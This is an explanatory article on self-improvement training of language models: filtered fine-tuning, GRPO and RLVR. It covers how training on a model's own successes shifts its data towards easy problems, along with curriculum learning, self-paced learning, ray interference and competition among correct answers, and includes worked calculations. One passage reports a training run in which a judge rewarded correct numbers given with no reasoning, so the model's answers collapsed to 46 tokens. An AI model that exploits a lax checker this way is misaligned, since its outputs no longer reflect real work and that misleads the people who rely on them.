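# Self-selected training data and the narrowing of competence in self-improving AI models

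## How a model's own successes come to choose its training data

A large language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Many then train it further on its own output. They give it problems, keep or reward the attempts that succeed, and adjust the model to make similar attempts more likely. The problems are usually in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a final number or run a program against tests.

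The method is attractive because nobody has to write out solutions by hand. However, problems the model usually solves supply plenty of successful attempts to train on, while problems it almost never solves supply few or none. The model's current ability therefore determines much of the next round's training data. Researchers disagree about whether this leads to steady improvement or to a model that grows more reliable at what it could already do while its weaker skills stall or decline.

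### The loop

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, describes the basic procedure for school mathematics. The current model writes eight solutions to every training problem. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and drops the solutions that fail. Training on the remaining solutions produces a slightly different model, which then writes eight new solutions per problem for the next round. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, use the same stages but draw 50 answers per problem. Repeated rounds make up a self-improvement loop. The data form a self-selected training distribution, because a different model given the same problems would produce a different training set.

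In the ordinary version, people still choose the problems, and selection determines how many usable answers each problem contributes. That number depends on the problem's success rate, p, which is the probability that one sampled answer to it is correct.

The judge can be something other than an answer key. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes loops that treat the most common answer across many samples as correct, and loops in which the model grades its own work. An answer key can also miss errors. Zhang gives the example of a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct total of 45, so it passes a check on the final answer. In this literature, "correct" usually means only that the judge accepted the answer.

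### Three ways to train on the results

Filtered fine-tuning treats the model's correct answers as if a teacher had written them. Training raises the probability of each token in each kept answer and ignores the wrong answers. STaR (2022) is the best-known early example. Every kept answer counts equally, so a problem with seven correct answers counts seven times as much as a problem with one, unless the developer caps the number per problem. Versions differ in which model they train each round. Zhang continues from the latest model, whereas *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) returns to the original model each time to limit overfitting. This resets the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the latest model still writes the answers, so the selection carries over from round to round.

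Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses incorrect answers. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem, trains the model to favour the correct one, and then samples new pairs from the updated model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, runs the loop in much smaller steps. The training program samples the model's answers to a batch of problems, checks them, adjusts the model, and then has the adjusted model answer the next batch. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses batches of 512 problems, with 16 answers per problem. Practitioners call each sampled answer a rollout, and call training on-policy when the rollouts come from the current model.

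A common RLVR algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. GRPO draws a group of rollouts for the same problem and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the effect. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. With four correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven correct, each success gets only +0.38, and the single failure gets −2.65. The rarer outcome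 always has the stronger effect per rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages on problems where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem produces no reward signal in that step. The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that GRPO includes a tiny constant to keep the division stable. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy. This penalty acts on every rollout, but it contains no information about which answer was right.

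The DAPO system discards these groups and keeps sampling more problems until the batch is full, so that every group in it contributes to training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when every problem gets the same number of rollouts, the hardest and easiest problems are the most likely to drop out, which shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

### How much each problem contributes

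The arithmetic is easiest to follow with three problems whose success rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, and eight samples of each.

| Success rate | Correct answers, on average | Share of the filtered data | Chance of no correct answer | Chance of no GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 62% | practically 0 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 34% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 3% | 66% | 66% |

The three problems start the round with equal weight, but filtered fine-tuning gives the easiest 18 times the weight of the hardest. The hardest problem is missing from the data in about 66% of rounds, because the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95^8.

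Drawing more samples does not change the average shares, because all three counts grow in proportion. It only makes a problem less likely to end up with no correct answers, and a 95% chance of at least one correct answer to the hardest problem takes 59 samples. Real problem sets contain harder problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its programming benchmark with three problems on which Codex, OpenAI's early code model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last would need about 600 samples for the same 95% chance.

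GRPO divides the training signal differently among the problems. The sum of the absolute values of a problem's advantages is a rough measure of how strongly the problem affects the model's weights. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the eight samples, the easy problem accounts for 26% of the total, the middle one for 59% and the hard one for 15%, up from 3% under filtered fine-tuning. Once the model's success rate on a problem reaches 1, GRPO gets no signal from it, while filtered fine-tuning still adds eight correct answers to the training data every round.

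A problem with a success rate of zero contributes nothing to either method, however many rounds go by. Only training on other problems can raise that rate above zero, and much of the disagreement is about how often that happens.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Two measures recur throughout the debate. Pass@1 is the average success rate over a set of problems, which matters to someone who asks once and takes the answer. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and for a set of problems it is the average of that value across the set.

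Putting an observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all k-sized selections that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer among eight samples, their method estimates pass@4 as 0.50, while putting the observed rate into the formula gives 0.41.

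Researchers treat pass@k at large k, often 256, as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this the model's coverage in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. The measure can overstate what a model can solve, because if the judge checks only the final answer, a problem counts as solved after one lucky guess in 256 attempts.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together on any single problem. They can move in opposite directions only across a set of problems. Suppose training changes the success rates on the same three problems as follows.

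| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 48% | 99% |
| After training | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 60% | 82% |

The trained model is better for someone who asks once, but the original model is better for someone who can make 64 attempts and check them. A small gain in p raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 64, this rate is practically zero for a problem the model solves half the time, because 64 attempts are already almost certain to include a success. The large gain on the middle problem therefore adds almost nothing to pass@64. The hard problem's success rate drops by only four percentage points, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 47%.

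For the same reason, two models with equal pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. If all three problems had a success rate of 0.48, pass@8 would be above 99%, but with rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 it is 78%. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) derives that, to a second-order approximation, this shortfall grows in proportion to the variance of success rates across problems. Training that pushes success rates towards 1 on easy problems and leaves them near 0 on hard ones can raise the average and still lower pass@k.

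### What counts as narrowing

In the example, the model lost ability on one problem while gaining on two others, which is narrowing across problems. Under neglect, by contrast, the hard problem stays at 0.05 while the rest improve. Neglect widens the gap between strong and weak skills, but the model loses no ability, so neglect alone cannot lower pass@k.

A model narrows within a problem when it concentrates on fewer of the correct ways to solve it. Suppose a model solves a geometry question with coordinates 30% of the time and with similar triangles another 30%. After training, it solves the question with coordinates 70% of the time and never with similar triangles. Its success rate has risen from 60% to 70%, and pass@k has risen at every k, even though one of the two methods has disappeared. Pass@k cannot show this loss, so finding it requires counting distinct solutions.

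*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally. It expresses a problem's success rate as the sum of the probabilities of all its correct solutions, and a few solutions can come to make up most of that sum without changing it. But the "diversity collapse" in the title refers to a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k at large k, which is a pattern across problems. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper measured the loss of solutions within a problem or the loss across problems. The two may be connected, if the method that drops out on one problem is the method that another problem needs.

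Forgetting is an older and broader idea. *CapTrack* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data, and *RL's Razor* (2025) describes it as the loss of earlier capabilities when a model trains on new tasks. For example, a model might lose some of its French while learning to program. Narrowing across problems needs no new task. The problem stays in the training pool, but the model gets worse at it because few of its answers pass the judge. Negative interference, in which an update that helps one problem lowers performance on another, can cause either forgetting or narrowing.

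Narrowing is most often confused with model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use that term for a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on data that earlier generations produced. In early collapse, the model loses rare events, the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that distribution and is often much less varied. They attribute the effect to indiscriminate training on generated text, with no judge to reject bad output, whereas a self-improvement loop has a judge and takes its problems from outside.

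Training a model on its own successes resembles model collapse in that both rely on a finite number of samples. An output with a probability below 1 in M will appear, on average, less than once in M samples, and an output that does not appear cannot enter the next training set. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) finds several conflicting definitions of "model collapse" in use, sometimes within the same paper.

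### Three views of the loop

Training on a self-selected distribution may make a model's strong skills stronger and leave its weak ones with too little training data. Nguyen and colleagues say it is still debated whether RLVR lets a model do things that its base model (the model before RLVR) could not.

One view is that self-selection is a sound curriculum. As in self-paced learning, the model trains on easier problems first and becomes able to solve harder ones as it improves. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) argue in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that selection reinforces itself, because when a model's answers to solved problems become less varied, its answers to unsolved problems do too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that the losses come from updates misallocated to problems the model can already solve, and that these losses hide real gains on problems the base model could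 not solve.

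## The case that learning what is within reach first is a sound curriculum

On this view, a hard problem that contributes nothing to today's training is only postponed. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.05, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 34% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 0.2, the chance rises to 83%, and the problem starts to supply training data regularly without anyone intervening. Training on it sooner might do harm, because when a problem is far too hard for a model, a larger share of its few correct answers are lucky guesses.

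Training on easy examples before hard ones, known as curriculum learning, is an older idea than language models. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) gives two reasons why it can help. Easy examples can prepare a model to learn harder ones, which matters most in reinforcement learning tasks where an untrained model almost never earns a reward. Easy examples also tend to be cleaner, since mislabelled examples usually look hard. The survey's answer to whether curricula help is "yes, but not always", and it cites work in which the best order ran from hard to easy.

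### Self-paced learning

A curriculum needs some measure of which examples are easy. Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010), took that measure from the model itself. Each training example i has a loss L_i, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct label with its current parameters w. It also has a switch v_i, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it is not. Training looks for the parameters and switches that minimise

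Σ v_i L_i(w) − λ Σ v_i

plus a standard penalty on large parameters. Without the λ term, the cheapest choice would be to switch every example off. The term gives a credit of λ for each example in use, so including an example pays whenever its loss is below λ. (Kumar and colleagues write 1/K where later work writes λ.)

The procedure holds the model's parameters fixed while it selects every example whose loss is below λ, then refits the model to the selected examples. It raises λ after each round, by 30% in the original experiments, and repeats both steps until every example is selected and the fit stops improving.

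Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, which is one of the losses the method allows. An example enters when its loss is less than λ. Here are five examples at λ = 0.5 and, three increases later, at λ = 1.1.

| Example | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Loss − λ at λ = 0.5 | Loss − λ at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
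| B | 82% | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| C | 67% | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| D | 41% | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| E | 8% | 2.5 | +2.0 | +1.4 |

A, B and C enter at the lower value, and D joins at the higher one. In practice, refitting changes the losses between rounds. But even if E's loss stayed at 2.5, λ would exceed it at the seventh increase.

Kumar and colleagues compared self-paced learning with a standard method that uses all the examples from the start. In predicting whether a protein binds to a DNA sequence, the standard method got stuck in a very poor solution, with 50% test error, in 18 of 100 runs, while self-paced learning did so in one. In a task on photographs of mammals, test error fell from 16.9% to 15.4%, a small change compared with the variation between runs. On handwritten digits, the best test error improved for one of four pairs and stayed the same for the other three. So the main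 benefit was avoiding bad solutions, with modest gains in accuracy elsewhere.

### What protects the hard examples

Self-paced learning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model permanently. The schedule raises the loss threshold λ whether or not the model has improved, so training eventually includes even the hardest examples. These examples come with correct labels, so the model can learn from them without first being able to solve them.

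A self-improvement loop lacks both protections. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.001, the problem would have a loss of 6.9 in self-paced learning and would enter training, with the correct label attached, after at most eleven increases of λ from 0.5. A loop that draws eight answers per problem would produce a correct answer to it in about one round in 125, and has no schedule that would bring the problem in sooner.

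An answer key supplies only part of the missing label, because the model needs the steps that lead to the answer as well as the answer itself. Kumar and colleagues had a similar gap in their data, where each photograph came with the name of the animal but not its position. Their method filled in whichever position best fitted the known name. That position was sometimes wrong, but every photograph gave the model something to train on. The ordinary language-model loop doesn't fill in missing solution steps this way, so an unsolved problem provides no worked solution to train on.

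Wang and colleagues recount the standard definition of a curriculum, which Yoshua Bengio and co-workers gave in 2009. It is a sequence of reweightings of the training data that meets three conditions. The variety of the data (its entropy) must rise, no example's weight may fall, and the last stage must match the full target distribution. Filtered fine-tuning guarantees none of these. In the earlier three-problem example, the hard problem's success rate fell from 0.05 to 0.01 while the other two rates rose, which would cut the hard problem's share of the filtered data from 3% to 0.6%. Later definitions drop some or all of the conditions, so the loop can still count as a curriculum in a looser sense, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will eventually train on the hard examples.

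A defender can reply that the model's own progress serves the same function as λ, since a problem is hard only relative to a particular model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gives this some support. It tested a second OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on 15,470 problems that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems between the categories of never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. This shows that difficulty depends on the model, but because the two models were built separately, it does not show that a model's hard problems become reachable as it trains on its easy ones.

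Some problems are out of reach only because of limits developers set. When *MagicBeanStalk* raised the maximum length of gpt-oss-120b's answers from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6% with no change to the model. The number of attempts matters too. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a school-level word problem that a small Llama model first solved on its tenth attempt. GRPO with eight rollouts would have learned nothing from it. Twelve rollouts on that problem and four on an easier one would have produced correct answers to both, using the same total as eight on each. Something like a rising λ is therefore possible, but only if developers add it.

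### When the easy examples are all alike

Even with correct labels and a rising threshold, choosing examples by ease alone can give a lopsided selection for much of training. *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2014) found this when training systems to recognise events in video. For "birthday party", self-paced learning started with an indoor party and kept adding indoor parties because they resembled what the model had already learned. For "rock climbing", the first selections all showed outdoor bouldering, although there were also easy examples of people on artificial walls and snowy mountains.

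Their remedy divides the examples into groups, either given in advance or found by clustering, and adds a term to the objective:

Σ v_i L_i(w) − λ Σ v_i − γ Σ_j ‖v^(j)‖₂

Here v^(j) is the list of switches for group j, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. Since each switch is 0 or 1, the length for a group with n selected examples is √n. The first example from a group therefore earns an extra credit of γ, the second only 0.41γ and the third 0.32γ. This leads to a simple selection rule. Rank the examples in each group from the lowest loss to the highest, and include the one at rank i if

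loss < λ + γ / (√i + √(i − 1))

Suppose A, B and C from the table belong to one group, while D and E belong to another. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the thresholds at ranks one, two and three are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.39. A and B are still selected. C is left out because its loss of 0.4 is just above the third threshold. D, with a loss of 0.9, is selected because it is the easiest in its group and only has to fall below the first threshold. The model still trains on three examples, but they now cover both groups.

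Diversity alone is a poor guide for choosing training examples. When Jiang and colleagues set λ to zero in their climbing example, leaving only the diversity term, the selection included a video of a bear climbing a rock. With both the easiness and diversity terms, the method did better than ordinary self-paced learning on all three datasets. On the largest, with about 32,000 internet videos, training on everything at once scored a mean average precision of 8.3 out of 100. Over ten runs, self-paced learning averaged 8.6 and the diverse version 9.8. The 95% interval around 8.6 was 0.42 either way, so easy-first training had no clear advantage on that dataset until the researchers added diversity. They also expected the benefit of adding diversity to disappear if the groups did not reflect real differences in the data.

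Soviany (2020), in *Curriculum Learning with Diversity for Supervised Computer Vision Tasks*, dealt with the case where whole classes are hard. Potted plants and bottles tend to sit in the background of photographs, so an easy-first order reaches them late, and the delay gets worse if the dataset contains few of them. Soviany estimated each image's difficulty, d, with a model trained on how long people took to find objects in pictures. A second score, u, records how often training has already visited the classes in the image. Both run from −1 to 1, and the chance of drawing an image at step t is proportional to

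[1 − α·d·e^(−ct) − (1 − α)·u·e^(−ct)]^k

with α = 0.5, k = 5 and a small decay rate c. Early in training, when the exponential factor is close to 1, an easy image from a neglected class has a weight of 32 and a hard image from a much-visited class has a weight of 0. A hard image from a neglected class gets the same weight, 1, as an easy image from a common one. If the formula used difficulty alone (α = 1), the hardest images would have a weight of 0 whatever their class. The preferences fade with time. By step 30,000 the extremes are about 2.1 and 0.4, and eventually every image is equally likely. The method beat both random order and an ordinary easy-first curriculum on two datasets of photographs.

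These remedies rely on groups or classes that someone has identified, and on labels whose correctness doesn't depend on the model's ability. Later work adapts rebalancing to language models, where the relevant groups are harder to define.

### When the learner supplies its own labels

Semi-supervised learning removes the second of those supports. A model trains on a small labelled dataset, predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled one, and trains on those predictions as well. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) examined which classes gain from this. In the methods they tested, the model predicts a label for an image and then learns to give altered copies of the image the same label. This makes the model more robust when the prediction is right, but teaches it to repeat the mistake more consistently when the prediction is wrong. The model labels most images correctly in classes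 it already recognises well, but mislabels many in classes it recognises badly.

To compare classes fairly, they defined a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy before)

If a class starts at 60% and reaches 75%, but would have reached 90% with true labels throughout, its ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means the class got worse. According to an approximate condition that Zhu and colleagues also derived, this happens when the harm from a class's wrong labels exceeds the benefit of having more examples.

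In both image and text datasets, classes with higher starting accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even when all classes were the same size. Classes lost accuracy mainly when labels were few and uneven. With 150 labelled photographs (20 for each of five classes and 10 for each of the other five), two classes lost accuracy under one method and four under another. A further test used online comments, divided into eight groups by the race mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic.

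| Labelled comments | Groups that lost accuracy | Standard deviation of the benefit ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | 19.3 |
| 400, labelled data balanced | 2 of 8 | 17.3 |
| 400, labelled and unlabelled data balanced | 1 of 8 | 15.3 |
| 800, labelled and unlabelled data balanced | 0 of 8 | 7.6 |

Balancing the unlabelled comments helped, and doubling the number of true labels helped more. But balancing is impractical because it requires already knowing the comments' labels.

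Zhu and colleagues qualify their title. In most of their cases, the strong classes gained more and the weak ones gained little, though some weak classes gained a good deal. In the terms used for language models, this is mostly neglect, with narrowing across classes in the harsher settings. The comparison with language models is imperfect because a loop with an answer key discards most wrong answers. Its weak skills mainly lack data, whereas the weak classes here trained on errors. A loop that treats the model's most common answer as correct is much closer to the semi-supervised case.

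### Medium difficulty in reasoning models

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides the most direct evidence for the curriculum view in RLVR. The researchers sorted the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by how three models performed on them in eight attempts before training. They then ran GRPO on each subset with the same total number of rollouts. The scores below are pass@1 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

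| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy (8 of 8 correct) | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard (0 of 8 correct) | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Of the training sets, medium problems gave all three models their highest scores, while hard problems left two of the three below where they started. The two Qwen models scored 6 and 12 points higher with medium problems than with hard ones. The advantage of medium problems over the whole dataset is less than one point for each model, and it is fragile. For the smallest model, it depends on AIME 2024, a 30-question benchmark on which the medium-trained model solved one more question than the model trained on the whole dataset. Without that benchmark, training on the whole dataset scores slightly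 higher. Elsewhere the paper lists a different score, 36.7, for full-data training of what appears to be the same model, and the difference between the two reported scores is larger than the advantage of medium problems. The DeepSeek model did not improve with any subset.

The definition of "medium" is also unclear. The main text includes every problem the model solves at least once in eight attempts, while the appendix excludes those it solves all eight times. Under the broader definition, the result means that a developer can drop the problems the model never solves without lowering pass@1.

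A second experiment helps explain why hard problems did so little good. The researchers trained the 1.5B model on a single problem at a time, using ten problems from each category. The base model scored 64.0% on a 500-question test. It scored between 65.0% and 68.6% after training on one easy problem, between 64.6% and 72.0% after one medium problem, and between 48.0% and 71.4% after one hard problem. In the worst documented case, a geometry question, the program had rewarded an answer that gave the correct number with no reasoning. Over 58 training steps, the model's average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on other tests fell too. This fits the argument that training on rare successes is unreliable, although a judge that checked the reasoning would have rejected that answer.

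Hard problems became more useful for training once the researchers brought them within reach. They rewrote each problem to state the answer and ask for one of the numbers in the original question. Training on the rewritten problems gave an average score of 36.9, about the same as training on the full dataset and well above the 31.9 from the original problems.

All of these scores are pass@1, which can rise while coverage falls. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* measured pass@1 and coverage (as pass@256) in nine GRPO runs, using easy, medium and hard training sets with 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. More rollouts raised pass@1 slightly in every set. But with more rollouts, pass@256 fell on easy problems, rose on hard ones, and peaked at eight rollouts on medium ones. A developer who cares about coverage therefore has a reason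 to keep using rollouts on hard problems, even where medium ones give better pass@1.

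## The case that success-driven training feeds on itself

The curriculum view holds only if progress on easy problems helps with hard ones, or at least does not hurt performance on them. Older research on reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt this. All of a model's skills share one set of weights, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. When a model trains on its own successes, the stronger skill tends to produce the larger update. Similarly, different correct answers to the same problem compete for probability. Both effects can be shown exactly in very small models.

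### Two tasks and a shared bias

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a learner with only three adjustable numbers. It sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and every other choice earns nothing. Researchers call this kind of one-step choice a contextual bandit. The two contexts act as two tasks, with success rates J₁ and J₂:

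J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. θ₁ affects only task 1, and θ₂ affects only task 2. θ₃ is a bias towards action 1 that applies in both contexts, so raising it helps task 1 and hurts task 2.

The learner tries an action and, if the action earns a reward, becomes more likely to choose it again. One small step of filtered fine-tuning does the same with whole answers. On average, the parameters move in the direction that raises J₁ + J₂ fastest. Write a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), which are the slopes of σ at the two success rates. The gradients, which show how each success rate responds to the three parameters, are then

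∇J₁ = a × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = b × (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A positive cosine means that improving one task helps the other, and a negative cosine means that it harms the other (negative interference). Here the gradients' dot product is −ab and their lengths are a√2 and b√2, so the cosine is −1/2 whatever the parameters are.

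Each success rate changes at a speed equal to the dot product of its own gradient with the sum of the two gradients:

J₁′ = 2a² − ab

J₂′ = 2b² − ab

The squared term is a task's gain from its own practice, and ab is its loss to the other task. Both tasks lose the same amount, but a weak task gains much less. Suppose J₁ is 0.3 and J₂ is 0.05, so a = 0.21 and b = 0.0475. Task 1 improves at a rate of 0.078. Task 2 gains 0.0045 from its own practice and loses 0.0100 to task 1, so its success rate falls at a rate of about 0.005, even though the learner practises both tasks equally often.

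### Why a weak task learns slowly

Supervised learning would prevent this decline, because the training program supplies the correct action in every context. From the same starting point, the weak task improves at a rate of about 0.057. The tasks conflict as much as before, since the cosine is still −1/2, but how strongly each task pushes on the parameters has changed.

Under supervised learning, a task with success rate u influences the model's updates in proportion to 1 − u, which measures how much the model still has to learn. Under on-policy training, the influence is proportional to u(1 − u), because the model has to succeed at a task before it can learn from it. The extra factor of u means that the model learns slowly on tasks where it rarely succeeds.

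GRPO falls in between. With large groups, the standard deviation it divides by is √(u(1 − u)), so each task contributes to the update in proportion to √(u(1 − u)). The second-to-last row applies the same equations to GRPO, which came after the 2019 paper.

| Training method | Strength of a task's push | Rate for the strong task (0.3) | Rate for the weak task (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, rewards of 0 and 1 | u(1 − u) | +0.078 | −0.005 |
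| GRPO with large groups | √(u(1 − u)) | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Supervised | 1 − u | +0.095 | +0.057 |

Supervised learning can also reduce performance on a task, but only if that task is well ahead of the other. With J₂ at 0.05, performance on task 1 would fall if J₁ were above 0.525, and task 2 would catch up. Early in on-policy training, by contrast, performance falls on the weaker task.

### Winner-take-all regions and plateaus

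Schaul and colleagues call the learning dynamics winner-take-all when training improves one task and none of the others. With two tasks, this happens when either a or b is more than twice the other. When both success rates are low, this means that one is less than about half the other. If starting points near zero are spread evenly across all directions, about 59% of them lie in a winner-take-all region. With GRPO's square root, the cutoff falls from a half to a quarter, and the share of starting points in a winner-take-all region falls to 31%.

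Solving the equations numerically with starting values of 0.3 and 0.05 shows how long it takes before the weak task starts to improve. Time is scaled so that the parameters change at a rate equal to the gradient.

| | On-policy | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Strong task reaches 0.9 | time 9 | time 13 |
| Lowest point of the weak task | 0.011, near time 30 | 0.05, at the start |
| Weak task is back at 0.05 | near time 100 | never below it |
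| Weak task reaches 0.9 | near time 120 | time 13 |

The strong task suppresses the weak one until it has almost nothing left to learn. Its push then fades, but by that time the weak task succeeds so rarely that it can barely push either. Total progress slows to about 0.0004 per unit of time, some 200 times slower than at the start. This is a plateau, a stretch where the learning curve is almost flat before it rises again. (The name "ray interference" comes from a diagram of the learning paths that looks a little like a ray fish.)

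In simulations that started with an average success rate of 0.1, 20% of on-policy runs crossed a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less. Even a run whose progress falls only to 0.0001 takes about ten times as long as one in which both tasks improve together. Slow plateaus were more likely when the starting success rates were more uneven.

The effect needs both interference and coupling, in which current performance determines what the learner can learn next. Ray interference disappeared when the researchers gave each task its own network or otherwise removed the shared bias. It also disappeared when they kept the shared bias but trained on randomly chosen actions or supplied labels. Replacing the three-parameter learner with wider or deeper neural networks made no qualitative difference.

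Supervised learning can also plateau. Schaul and colleagues point to earlier work in which deep linear networks learned one component at a time from labelled data. They suspect the cause there is different, because low performance does not slow learning in the same way.

With eight tasks that all interfered with one another, the learner typically mastered about three before its first plateau. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with one new task per step, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the last task starts from a much lower success rate because it has lost ground through every earlier stage. Second, any step that improves it may also disturb the seven tasks already learned, which then pull the parameters back. The only changes that survive are those that leave the seven tasks alone,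 which take time to find.

Their paper also warns against a curriculum that gives a task more practice because the learner has recently made progress on it. This strengthens the winner-take-all effect, since the extra practice goes to a task that is already winning.

### Delayed or lost?

In this model, the weak task always recovers eventually if its success rate is above zero. The equations have four resting points, one for each combination of the two tasks being fully learned or fully failed. Only the point where the learner has mastered both tasks is stable. The two points where it has mastered one task and always fails the other are saddle points, which attract the learner from some directions and repel it in others. The learner can stay near a saddle point for a very long time before moving away.

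Real training runs stop, however. If a developer ends the example run at time 30, the average success rate will have risen from 0.18 to about 0.50, while the weak task's pass@64 will have fallen from 96% to about 52%. This is the familiar pattern of higher pass@1 and lower coverage, and the developer could not tell from the final model that the loss was temporary.

The equations also describe average updates, as if the learner could take unlimited samples. With eight rollouts, the chance that every attempt at the weak task fails rises from 66% at the start to 91% when performance on that task is lowest. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but most contain no successful attempt at the weak task.

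### Competition among correct answers

Suppose the model answers a single problem by choosing from a fixed list of complete answers. Each answer i has a score z_i, called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, with p_i proportional to e^(z_i). The problem's success rate, Z, is the total probability of the correct answers.

Training raises Z, the total probability of the correct answers. A gradient step of size 1 raises the logit of a correct answer i by p_i(1 − Z), where p_i is that answer's probability, and lowers the logit of a wrong answer j by p_j Z. The logits of correct answers that are already likely therefore rise the most, although every correct answer earns the same reward.

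Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so Z is 0.3. One step raises their logits by 0.14 and 0.07. This multiplies the ratio between their probabilities by e^0.07, raising it from 2 to about 2.15. The gap between the boosts then grows as the probabilities move further apart.

How far the ratio moves before the model becomes reliable depends on how probability is spread among the wrong answers. If a single wrong answer holds the other 0.7, the ratio reaches about 5 by the time the success rate is 0.9. If the 0.7 is spread over a very large number of wrong answers, the ratio passes 30, because lowering the logit of any one of them does little to raise the success rate and the correct answers' logits have to rise much further.

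None of this requires bad luck in sampling, because the calculation uses exact average updates. The training objective does not require narrowing either. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the standard RLVR objective gives the same maximum score to any model that is always right, whether it always gives one correct answer or divides its probability evenly among all of them. They conclude that the training process determines which of these models results. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the objective scores all correct answers equally but its gradient is steeper for those that are already likely.

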